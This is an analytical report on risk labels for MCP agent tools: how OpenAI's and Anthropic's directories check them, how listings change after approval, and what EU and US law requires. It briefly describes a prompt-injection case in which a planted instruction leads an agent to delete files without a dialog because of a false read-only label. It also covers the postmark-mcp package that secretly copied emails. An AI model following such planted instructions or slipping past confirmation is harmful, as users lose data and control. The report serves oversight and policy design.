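Medical devices now carry a unique identifier that links an incident to a particular model. A local software package can be identified just as exactly by its digital fingerprint. A remote server has no equivalent identifier, and if a user reports that a "read-only" tool deleted a file the day before, the operator may already have replaced the faulty code. A host could preserve some of the evidence by recording the time of each call, the tool's label at that time and the server's reply.

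Users may also fail to notice the harm. A missing file can go undiscovered for months, and copying a file leaves the original in place. If the host skipped the approval dialog because of a false label, the user may not know that the agent called the tool. Most users have never seen the label, so they would probably blame the model and report the problem to the company that made it.

The Model Context Protocol does not require anyone to report a false label. A user can complain to the tool's author, who can correct the label without telling other users. Manufacturers of class I medical devices face little other checking, but the law requires them to report serious harm. The host company is better placed than most tool authors to spot a pattern, because it may receive complaints from many users of the same server.

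Withdrawal is the easiest condition for software to meet. A host that keeps a list of blocked servers can within hours stop its users' agents from calling a tool, whereas withdrawing a hip implant from sale does nothing for patients who already have one. But the block protects only that host's users. Someone who installed the same package in another program can keep running it with the same false label.

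## How agent-tool directories check labels before and after listing

OpenAI and Anthropic already act somewhat like certifiers. Each runs a directory of servers for its own users and rejects tools that have no risk labels. They differ most in how they handle servers that change after approval.

### How OpenAI reviews a server

OpenAI distributes servers inside packages called plugins, through a directory that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex share. A developer first verifies a personal or business name. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer then connects the server and proves control of its domain by placing a code there.

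OpenAI next scans the server and imports each tool's name, description, arguments and labels. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a developer can't correct a label on the submission form, so OpenAI reviews the labels the server sends. If the server wrongly marks a lookup tool `readOnlyHint: false`, the developer has to change the server and scan it again.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require an explicit true or false for `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`. For part of 2026, developers also had to explain in writing why each value was right. OpenAI announced this rule in the spring in a forum post, *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*. The current guidelines no longer include this rule, but the page on review requirements still describes the explanations.

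A written explanation gives the reviewer a specific claim to test, and may make an author think about a label that came from a template. A language model can write the explanation, though. OpenAI's *chatgpt-app-submission* (2026) instructs a coding agent to read each tool's code, compare it with the declared labels and draft the explanation. That probably corrected some honest mistakes before submission. But a reviewer who connects to a remote server doesn't have its code, and can compare the explanation only with what the server does in tests.

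OpenAI may scan the server automatically, review it by hand, or both. The developer supplies a video, a demo account with sample data, five requests that the plugin should carry out, and three that it should not. In OpenAI's example of a notes plugin, the five it should carry out use only two tools, one that searches notes and one that reads them, and the three it should not carry out include "Delete all my notes."

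Eight requests can leave many tools untried. Half of the working local servers in Afsar's random sample had at least eight tools, and about one in twenty had 46 or more. If the reviewer tries only what is on the developer's list, a mislabelled tool might never run during the review.

The labels matter more under some ChatGPT permission settings than others. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, users have been able to choose since June 2026 whether connected apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. A false read-only label could presumably prevent a permission prompt under either of the last two settings.

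### How Anthropic reviews a server

Anthropic's directory lists servers, which the company calls connectors. When a developer submits one, Anthropic's portal reads its list of tools, groups them by whether they are labeled as read-only or write tools, and flags any without a label. The developer must confirm that they have run every tool. Anthropic then automatically scans the server for compliance with its policies and, by default, lists it as a Community connector.

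Every tool needs a title and either `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint`. Claude can run a tool marked read-only without asking the user to confirm each call, but it always prompts the user for one marked destructive.

Some connectors later receive a Verified label. Developers can't apply for it. Anthropic picks connectors from listings that its system flags as highly useful, and reviewers then test whether each tool works. This selection follows popularity, whereas medical device law sets the amount of scrutiny by risk. Popularity is a fair guide to how many people a fault would affect, but a poor guide to how badly it would hurt them. A little-used connector that can delete a company's customer records may get only the automatic scan, while reviewers test every tool in a popular train timetable connector.

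Even the functional test may miss a false label. The published criteria cover whether a tool responds successfully to valid input and gives useful error messages. A tool marked read-only could do both and still delete a record, which the reviewer would notice only by comparing the account before and after the call. The criteria don't mention such a comparison. Anthropic tells users that verification "isn't a security audit".

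Claude also runs a connector's tools the same way whether the connector is Community or Verified, so a false `readOnlyHint` can remove the dialog in either case. Anthropic advises users to connect only to developers they trust, but users probably know less about a server than Anthropic does.

Anthropic makes labels easier to check by rejecting any tool that mixes reading and writing, such as a general `api_request` tool that lets the model choose between GET, which normally fetches data, and DELETE. No single label suits that tool, because marking it destructive makes users confirm every harmless lookup, while marking it read-only lets it delete data without confirmation. Its author has to split it into a reading tool and one or more writing tools. OpenAI similarly forbids a general-purpose tool that runs operations the developer has not listed separately for review.

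After the split, a reviewer can assess each tool against one label. The request type still only suggests whether a tool changes data, because a badly designed service may make changes in response to a GET.

### Rejections and unclear verdicts

Missing labels are the most common reason for rejection, accounting for 30% of rejections, according to an FAQ that Anthropic had online in April 2026. Anthropic does not say what share of submissions it rejects, so the share of all submissions that fail for this reason is unknown. The FAQ gives no figure for false labels.

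The FAQ's example may have caused a few of these failures. It puts `readOnlyHint` directly in the tool's entry, while the protocol places it inside an `annotations` object. If a developer copied the example exactly, a host might not find the label. The portal now flags missing labels before submission, so their share of rejections has probably fallen since April.

OpenAI gives no comparable figure, but developers have posted some of its rejections. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim describes one in which OpenAI said that one or more labels did not seem to match the tool's behaviour, but did not name the tool. OpenAI also asked for an explicit true or false on every tool, so the developer couldn't tell whether a label was missing or wrong. Hyunje_kim guessed that the problem was a tool that was marked read-only but created a session on the company's own servers. If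 so, the review caught a wrong label that could have removed a dialog.

Other developers had similar trouble. In the roundup thread, one reported that OpenAI had rejected the same app four times, after a wait of one to two weeks each time, and asked which label was wrong. Another found no sign in the server's logs that anyone had tested it. For a while, replies to OpenAI's rejection emails bounced because of a configuration error. Developers who pass review have little reason to post about it, so we can't tell from these complaints how often reviews go wrong.

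Vague verdicts could still make labels less accurate, because a developer who doesn't know which label is wrong may change several until the app passes. OpenAI's portal now lists automated findings for each tool, which should reduce the guessing. Developers can also appeal a finding on a published tool.

Some disputes come from the definitions, which differ between the protocol and the two directories:

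| Tool | Protocol | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a note to a private account | Not destructive | Not destructive | Unclear, since the rule covers tools that "modify or delete data" |
| Overwrites a note, with an undo button | Destructive | Destructive | Destructive |
| Sends an email | Not destructive, because it only adds | Destructive if nobody can take the email back | Unclear |

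A server normally sends the same labels to every host, so an author who wants to be listed in both directories has to choose labels that satisfy both. Marking a doubtful tool destructive is the cautious choice, but it means users see more dialogs.

`openWorldHint` is no clearer. In Hyunje_kim's thread, someone who appears to work for OpenAI conceded that it "isn't super well-defined" and said it marks effects that people other than the user can see. Posting a Slack message would count. But under OpenAI's current guidelines, a web search is open-world even though no other person sees its effect.

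### The official registry and Microsoft

The official registry checks little beyond who controls a server's name. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that a publisher needs the GitHub account or internet domain that matches the name. The registry has no field for tool definitions, so it has no labels to check. Its identity check is stricter in one respect than that of Anthropic's directory, which does not require developers to prove that they own the server's domain.

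In May 2025, Microsoft announced tougher rules for servers listed in its registry on Windows. The rules required signed code, security tests, a declaration of the access each server needs, and tool definitions that cannot change while the server is running. Such rules make later changes easier to notice. However, a signature proves who published the code, and a publisher can still sign a tool with a false read-only label.

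### When a listed tool changes

After a developer first publishes a plugin, OpenAI scans the plugin's server daily and compares its tools with the approved definitions, including their labels. If the developer has deleted a tool, it disappears from the directory's list at once. A new tool stays hidden until it passes automated checks. If a definition has changed, the old one remains in use until the new one passes.

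OpenAI keeps a copy of each definition but no copy of the server's code, and every call goes to the live server. An operator can therefore change what a tool does without changing anything that the scan compares.

Anthropic leaves more to the developer. According to the July 2026 version of its *Manage your listing after publishing*, there was "no scheduled re-review" of servers, and Claude would pick up new tools at the next connection. The current version omits that phrase, but Anthropic still lets developers add or change tools without resubmitting. A reviewer must approve changes to the tool names shown on the listing page, but not changes to the tools themselves. The directory policy mentions Anthropic's "ongoing reviews", and the terms allow Anthropic to test a server at any time but don't require it to monitor any.

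The table shows how four changes would play out under these procedures.

| What the operator does | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|
| Relabels `delete_file` as read-only | Keeps the old label until the new one passes automated checks | Uses the new label from the next connection |
| Adds a tool | Hides it until it passes automated checks | Offers it from the next connection |
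| Makes `search_notes` delete notes and leaves its label alone | Sees no change in the definition | Sees no change in the definition |
| Makes `search_notes` save a search history and honestly removes its read-only label | Keeps the old read-only label until the new definition passes | Uses the new label from the next connection |

OpenAI's procedure is clearly safer in the first two cases. It can do harm in the last case, because the tool starts writing as soon as the operator deploys the new code, while ChatGPT still treats it as read-only. The label could stay wrong for up to a day, or longer if the checks hold the update. OpenAI asks developers to keep their servers compatible with the approved definition in the meantime, so a careful developer would publish the writing function as a new tool. OpenAI could also remove most of this delay by accepting changes to a more cautious label immediately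 and checking only changes to a less cautious one.

Both companies limit changes to a server's address. OpenAI requires a new plugin if the server moves to a different domain. In Anthropic's directory, people who have already connected stay on the old address until they add the connector again. These rules guard against the silent redirections that Kraishan found in the official registry, but an operator can still replace the machine behind an unchanged address.

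### How often listings change

A directory that rechecks its entries must decide how often. Bharti compared 120 snapshots of the official registry taken from 30 April to 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description. Among servers observed for long enough, about three-quarters never changed, and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of the changes.

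These are changes to a registry entry, whose description is limited to 100 characters. Bharti could not see the servers' tools or labels, and an operator could have rewritten every tool without affecting the figures.

Kraishan found that 4,547 servers, or 21% of the whole registry, changed what they advertise. That is close to the figure of about 25% in Bharti's data, although the studies cover different periods and count slightly different changes. Kraishan also reports a much higher rate of 51.1%, but this counts only the 8,900 servers with more than one published version. At least half of the servers that changed in Kraishan's data first did so within a day, so a review at installation could have been out of date almost immediately.

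A directory with few staff would miss most of the servers that later change their descriptions if it rechecked only the 5% that had changed most in the past. When Bharti ranked servers by their past changes, the top 5% included only about 20% of the existing servers that later changed their descriptions. It included about 10% of all servers that did so, because many were newcomers with no history to rank. Newcomers also change more often. In one group that Bharti followed from arrival, changes of any kind fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

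Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its text changes and rechecking every server in the registry at regular intervals. About 39 descriptions changed each day near the end of the study. Rechecking the whole registry weekly would add roughly 2,700 checks a day, and doing so monthly would add about 630.

OpenAI's daily scan applies the first half of this advice to tool definitions. Only a sweep that runs the tools could also detect changed behaviour, and that would be much less work for a directory than for the registry. DirJournal counted 369 Claude connectors on 19 June 2026, so retesting them all every month would have meant testing about 12 a day. The directory may well have grown since.

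An assessor also has to record exactly what it examined. Bharti's public scanner had 18,543 current verdicts, and 747 of them (4%) were for descriptions that the publisher had since replaced. About half of those were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had read an old copy of the registry.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that a package called postmark-mcp was secretly copying its users' emails. The package let an agent send messages through Postmark, an email service, and its first 15 versions apparently worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied each message to an address its developer controlled. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

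An accurate label on the email tool would have been the same before and after this change, since both versions sent data to outsiders. A confirmation dialog would not have helped much either, because the user would have seen the intended recipient and approved the call before the server added the hidden one.

Other checks might have limited the damage. Users installed postmark-mcp on their own machines, so a certificate tied to the digital fingerprint of version 1.0.15 would not have covered version 1.0.16. The directories' ownership rules could also have kept the package out. OpenAI does not approve plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to someone else's service, and Anthropic requires developers to use their own service or one they legitimately pass requests to. But if Postmark itself had run a remote server and a rogue employee had added the same line, there would have been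 no new package to fingerprint, and OpenAI's daily scan would have found the definitions unchanged.

### The host's interests as a certifier

A host company avoids the main weakness of notified bodies, which is that makers choose among competing certifiers and pay for the certificate. Anthropic charges nothing for a listing and promises everyone the same review process. A host can also act faster than a medical regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to remove a server at any time and for any reason.

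The host also bears some of the harm from a false label. If a connector wipes a user's files, the user suffers the loss and may blame Claude or ChatGPT and leave. Anthropic's terms pass part of this risk back to the developer, who must cover claims that arise from the software. That protection is worth little when the developer is a hobbyist with no money, so Anthropic still has a reason to care whether labels are accurate.

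Hosts also have reasons to be lenient. A host with more tools can do more for its users, so it loses something with every rejection. Anthropic makes every connector in its directory eligible for suggestions during a chat, and OpenAI has a guide for bringing plugins written for Claude into its own directory. Accepting a read-only label also benefits the host as well as the tool's author, because fewer dialogs make the product more pleasant to use.

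A host may be too strict with its rivals. OpenAI wants plugins to offer functions that its products lack. This keeps out pointless duplicates, but it also gives the company grounds to refuse tools that compete with its own features, and more tools could be refused as it adds features. Anthropic says it has no preferred connectors or faster review track, though it does form strategic partnerships with some companies. These are conflicts of interest, but no evidence here shows that either company has made a biased decision.

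A developer who fails the review can still reach users. In Claude, anyone with a server's address can add it as a Custom connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed. Rejection therefore hurts a developer less than losing a CE marking hurts a device maker, and it protects users less.

Neither company publishes how many of its listed tools have false labels or how often developers win appeals over labels. Anthropic computes a daily error rate for each connector, but the rate measures failed calls, and only the developer can see it. If a tool marked read-only deleted a record and returned a normal reply, the call would count as a success.

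## What EU and US law requires of agent tools

No EU or US law in force in December 2026 names a body to certify the labels on agent tools. The EU's new cybersecurity law comes closest, since from December 2027 it will require a CE marking on many programs that offer tools. But most makers will be able to assess their own software, and the assessment covers security, which only partly overlaps with the accuracy of the labels.

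### Which software needs an outside assessor

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. As with medical devices, a product's category determines who assesses it. The provision reproduced in Springlex's *Article 32 Conformity assessment procedures for products with digital elements* (2024) makes the manufacturer responsible for the assessment in every category, but requires it to involve an outside body for some products.

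| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anything not on the Act's lists | The manufacturer alone |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems | The manufacturer alone if it fully applies a recognised EU standard, otherwise usually a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, systems that run software containers | A notified body, or a certifier under an EU cybersecurity scheme |
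| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | As for class II, unless the Commission makes an EU cybersecurity certificate compulsory |

None of the lists has an entry for agent tools. A product belongs on a list only if its "core functionality" matches an entry, so a server that manages files or calendars would be an ordinary product. A server whose main job is storing passwords would probably be in class I. A server that includes a browser so that an agent can read web pages probably would not be in class I, because containing a listed product does not by itself put a larger product on the list. These classifications are inferences, since the Act does not mention MCP.

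A server that can delete a company's records therefore gets the same treatment as one that looks up the weather. The Commission can add categories, including for products that could damage many other products, but it normally has to give makers at least 12 months to adapt. Container software that can enforce a tool's read-only label may need an outside assessment, even though the tool running inside it does not.

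Makers of Class I products could not yet use the self-assessment route in summer 2026 because, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the EU had not yet formally listed a standard for any product category. If that hasn't changed when the duties begin, makers of password managers, which are in Class I, will need a notified body to assess their products.

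Most of the Act's duties begin on 11 December 2027, so no server needs a CE marking under it today. The rules on notified bodies have applied since 11 June 2026 and the reporting duty since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days of a fix. The reporting duty also covers products sold before December 2027.

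### Remote servers and free software

The Commission's July 2026 guidance helps classify the different kinds of server under the Cyber Resilience Act. It is not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators and notified bodies to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software counts as a product only if users receive it and run it on their side. Software they only access over the internet is usually outside the Act. The table applies these rules to five kinds of server.

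| Server | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Paid package that users install | Covered |
| Paid package that relies on its maker's own online service | Covered, together with the online service |
| Independent remote server that users connect to by its address | Not covered |
| Free open-source package from an individual | Not covered |
| Free open-source package from a company that also sells a paid version | Paid version covered, lighter duties for the free one |

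The third row could leave out much of the official registry, including the servers that are hardest for outsiders to check. An EU directive on network security applies to medium-sized and larger cloud companies, but it governs how they protect their systems.

Free software becomes a commercial product if its maker charges for it or requires users' personal data for purposes such as advertising. Under the Act's introductory text, charging more for support than it costs to provide may also be a sign of commercial activity. The guidance, as Orrick describes it, does not count the mere option to buy support separately as commercial activity, but an author who relied on the guidance could still lose in court.

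Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a company or foundation that supports free software without selling it may be an "open-source software steward". A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with regulators, but it cannot put a CE marking on the software. The Act also lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess free software. Such a programme could give free tools an outside assessor, but it would test them against the Act's security requirements rather than certify their risk class.

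Commercial distributors have to check that a product has its CE marking and paperwork, and must stop supplying it if they have reason to believe it breaks the rules. A directory that supplied paid packages might count as a distributor, but even then it would not have to run each tool and compare the result with the label.

### Whether a false label is a security flaw

The Act's security requirements do not mention tool labels. A manufacturer must tell users about a product's main functions and security properties, and a lawyer could argue that a false `readOnlyHint` makes this information wrong. But a machine-readable hint may not count as information for the user.

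A stronger argument is that the false label is a vulnerability, which the Act defines as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. For example, a paid local server might mark `delete_file` as read-only. If an attacker plants an instruction in a document and the agent follows it, the host skips the confirmation dialog because of the label. The label helped the attack succeed, so the maker might have to report it within 24 hours of finding out. The argument is weaker if the model picks the wrong file with no attacker involved, even though the user loses just as much.

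An update can also require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", such as one that changes the product's purpose or greatly changes its security risk. Adding a deletion tool to a server sold as read-only would probably qualify. But for an ordinary product, the maker decides whether an update qualifies and carries out any new assessment.

In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that AI agents now find and exploit flaws so quickly that a product can become unsafe, and its certificate out of date, without any change to the product. This is a serious problem for security certificates, but it matters less for a read-only label, which stays true as long as the code and the service behind it stay the same, however skilled attackers become.

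### Judging one's own AI system

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, and an ordinary `delete_file` tool is probably not one, because it only carries out fixed instructions. The agent that calls the tool is an AI system under the Act's definition, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes. The Act classifies the agent's risk mainly by what the agent is used for. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if all its tools are read-only.

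Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is meant for one of the sensitive uses on the Act's list. The system must pose no significant risk of harm and meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement.
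- It only prepares for an assessment.

A recruitment agent that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify for the exemption, but not if it also builds profiles of the applicants, because the exemption never covers profiling.

Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration in 2025, but lawmakers kept it in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. The entry will no longer include the summary of the provider's reasons or the list of countries where the system is on sale. The public will still see which condition the provider claims, but only the authorities can demand the reasoning. The provider must still record more than the protocol requires of a tool author.

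An authority can overrule a provider's classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The high-risk rules for the listed uses, including Article 6(4), start on 2 December 2027, more than a year later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

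Even a provider that accepts that its system is high-risk can usually assess the system itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those for remote face recognition, may need assessment by a notified body. The July amendments list "Agentic AI" among the technologies that notified bodies can apply to assess, but this only describes a certifier's expertise and doesn't require any agent or tool to have a certificate.

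The amendments also change who chooses the certifier in a few cases. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment the system needs. Some systems, such as those in regulated products, are exempt from this rule. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider pays that body directly, unlike the plants with assigned auditors in Gujarat.

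### How reliably companies classify their systems

Little direct evidence exists on how well companies apply the AI Act's risk classes, partly because the duty to apply them has not started. In 2023, the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under drafts of the Act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% not high-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. That 40% measures how unclear the drafts were, but not how often companies would choose the wrong class.

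When companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, it can be hard for outsiders to tell who is breaking it. In New York City, employers that use certain automated hiring software must publish an audit of its bias. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Since employers judge whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered, the researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law.

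The AI Act's database should remove some of this uncertainty, because a provider that claims the exemption has to register. However, a provider that decides its system has no listed use does not register, and nobody checks that decision in advance.

### What suppliers of tools owe

Article 25(4) of the AI Act is the provision that mentions tools most directly. It applies to anyone who supplies tools, services or components that a high-risk AI system uses. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

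Suppose a company sells a recruitment agent that uses another firm's paid calendar server. The two firms would have to agree on what the agent's provider needs to know about the server. That could well include whether `cancel_interview` permanently deletes the record. The article does not require that the labels be true or that an outsider check them, although the agent's provider could insist on both in the contract.

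Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The duty starts only when the high-risk rules do, in 2027 or 2028. It is unclear how the duty would apply to a server that a customer connects after buying the agent, because the agent's provider may never learn that the server exists. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to list every external action their agent can take and every system it connects to, but this is harder when customers can add tools freely.

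The July amendments made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. The new wording refers to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not include someone who only supplies components. A court might therefore allow a fine against the agent's provider but not against the tool's author.

### Compensation for harm in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even when it runs remotely, so it can cover servers that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Courts consider a product's labelling when deciding whether it is defective. A false `readOnlyHint` could therefore support a claim, although the directive does not mention labels that only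 software reads.

The directive covers only some of the losses that a false label can cause:

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A tool marked read-only destroys family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| The same tool wipes a company's customer records | No, because it excludes data used for professional purposes |
| A tool marked closed-world leaks private emails | Not for the leak alone, though medically recognised psychological harm would count |
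| A hobbyist's free open-source tool destroys family photos | Not from the hobbyist |

A company that loses its records would have to rely on its contract or national law. Contracts may not help much, because open-source licences commonly disclaim all responsibility for the software. Makers cannot use such a disclaimer to avoid liability under the directive.

The host company might also be liable if trusting an unchecked label made its own application defective. It is less likely to be responsible for the tool itself. Under the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer does not become responsible for someone else's software merely by making a connection possible or recommending a brand. A host could argue that its directory does no more than this, but a claimant could reply that the host reviewed and approved the server.

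### Deceptive labels under US law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. A commercial author who marks a deletion tool read-only has made a false statement, but most users never see it. The FTC could argue that the lack of a confirmation dialog misled them. The author could reply that the protocol defines the label as a hint that hosts should not trust.

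The host's own promises would be easier to challenge. If a company advertises that its agent always asks before changing anything, and the agent makes a change without asking because of a false label, users have relied on a statement they did see.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it, so a tool author's expected loss from a first false label may be small. State consumer laws sometimes also let users sue.

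US law also requires certifiers to carry out the checks they advertise. In 2014, the FTC charged TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, with skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. A private certifier of tool labels would run the same legal risk if it advertised regular retests and did not carry them out.

The main frontier AI bills before Congress (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act) target the developers of the most capable models, not those who build third-party tools. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability might cover some harm done through a mislabelled tool.

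## Comparing assurance regimes for tool labels

Getting hosts to ask before they run unlabelled tools would prevent more harm than any choice of certifier. In the worked example below, that default alone triggers a dialog for 180 of 200 destructive tools. The choice of regime determines what happens to the other 20, how many harmless tools also trigger dialogs, and who bears the cost.

| Regime | Who assigns the label | Who checks it | Who pays | After a change |
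|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration with cautious defaults | Author | Nobody | Nobody | Author updates the label |
| Certification by the host | Author | Host company | Host company | Host rescans, more or less often |
| Certifier hired by the maker | Author | Private certifier the author chooses | Author | Depends on the contract |
| Certifier assigned from a pool | Author | Private certifier an administrator chooses | Makers, through a levy | New version needs a new check |
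| Public classification | Authority | Authority | Taxpayers or fee-payers | Authority reclassifies |
| Technical limits | Author requests access | Host's software or the online service | Mostly the host | The limit still applies |

### Declarations, and hosts that check them

Self-declaration costs almost nothing, and the author usually knows the tool best. Yao and colleagues recommend that hosts ask users about every tool whose author has not marked it safe. In their recalculation, this left 5.4% of destructive pairs unapproved. The objection is that many users won't put up with the dialogs. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more labels than the protocol has. Developers who dislike dialogs will probably turn off a strict default.

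Making the servers responsible works badly. If every destructive tool refused to run until the user answered a question from the server, none would run without approval. But Yao and colleagues calculate that 71% of the pairings between these tools and host applications would end in a refusal, because most hosts don't relay such questions. Some servers would even refuse calls that the user had just approved in the host, since a server can't detect that approval. The researchers suggest a new message in which a host declares that it obtains human approval.

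Shi and colleagues propose that registries and marketplaces do some of the checking by requiring evidence that a tool's description matches its code, especially for high-impact tools, and showing users the result.

Windows combines technical limits with checks by the host under the listing rules that Microsoft (2025) announced. According to Microsoft's instructions for developers, a server no longer runs in the default mode if its tools stop matching its manifest. Listed servers run by default in a separate session with access only to approved resources, according to Microsoft's pre-release documentation. A mistake in the review therefore does less damage, although the same company still writes the rules, judges the servers and benefits from having more of them.

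### Certifiers that the maker hires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that has raised $15 million (Fortune, 2025), combines certification with insurance. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes an annual audit with technical retests every quarter. The tests cover unsafe tool calls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. BSI offers the audit of a company's policies and operations (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance based on the certificate, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*).

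AIUC's founders argue that insurance keeps the certifier honest, because AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes damage. A notified body has no such stake. Critics reply that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, which creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser adds that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent and which tools the audit covers.

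The insurance argument has some force, but an insurer can price a risk instead of refusing it. If an agent has a 4% chance of causing a $1 million claim, an insurer that charges a $50,000 premium still expects to profit before overheads. Customers also won't file claims for deleted files that they never trace to the agent. Finally, AIUC-1 certifies the agent, so the audit may not cover a server that a customer connects later.

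Several American states are trying a broader version of private certification, in which a government authorises private bodies of experts, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI systems. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that governments set the safety goals, IVOs work out how to measure them, and companies apply voluntarily for a seal of approval. In its case for a federal bill, Fathom argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules fixed in law, whereas competing verifiers can keep improving their methods.

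*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the laws so far. In September 2026 California passed a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) but required no developer to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five IVOs, and passing gives a company some helpful evidence in civil cases. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers. None of these laws targets labels on individual tools.

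Competition could make verifiers stricter or more lenient, depending on who chooses among them. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before auditors move to companies they audited, and restrictions on selling those companies other services. These rules are sensible, but a certifier that follows all of them can still lose a client by being strict.

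### Certifiers assigned from a pool, and public classification

Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of IVO away from the company. AI companies would pay into a compulsory fund on a sliding scale, and the fund's administrator would select and pay the IVO. A company could object to an assigned IVO by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The IVO would be paid for completing the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A separate oversight body would review some assessments at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints.

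This resembles the arrangement that made auditors in Gujarat far more accurate, though the administrator would use rotation or competition among qualified bidders instead of the lottery that the researchers used in India. The plan also has a rule that suits remote servers well. If a company withholds what the assessor needs, the assessor can report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so the company can't pass by withholding it.

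*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that public appointment adds bureaucracy and delay, and that private auditors may get less access to evidence than a public body would. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet. They would reserve IVOs for uses with serious risks, so an ordinary file server would probably never get its own assessment.

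None of these proposals has a public authority classify individual tools. In the closest arrangement, lawmakers decide which uses need checking and someone else does the checking. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a bill under which a public commission would publish criteria for assessing AI systems and set procedures for suspending auditors. If a public authority classified every tool, all hosts would at least share the same definition of "destructive", but developers can publish tools much faster than an authority can classify them.

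### Signed manifests and technical limits

A signed manifest is a machine-readable statement about a tool, with a digital signature that exposes later tampering. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that every server sign a record containing a fingerprint of the tool's definition, its version, a timestamp and a fingerprint of the software it depends on. A log would keep these records, as existing logs do for the certificates behind secure websites. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a manifest that also lists the permissions a server requests and their expiry date.

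Such records would help a host notice a changed label, but a signature doesn't show what the code does, as Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) adds a check on the signer. The host keeps a list of keys it trusts and, for each key, the levels of data sensitivity its holder may certify. It also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server. In Metere's Gmail example, the agent may search messages and draft replies, but the host refuses a call to `delete_everything` before anything reaches Google, even if the server offers that tool. MCP labels have no field for who checked them, and a signed statement of this kind could supply that information.

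The design has gaps, most of which Metere acknowledges. It can't stop an approved server from misusing a permitted tool, and it leaves revoking a single signed statement to future work. Until that is possible, a host that learns a statement is false has to block the server or stop trusting the signer.

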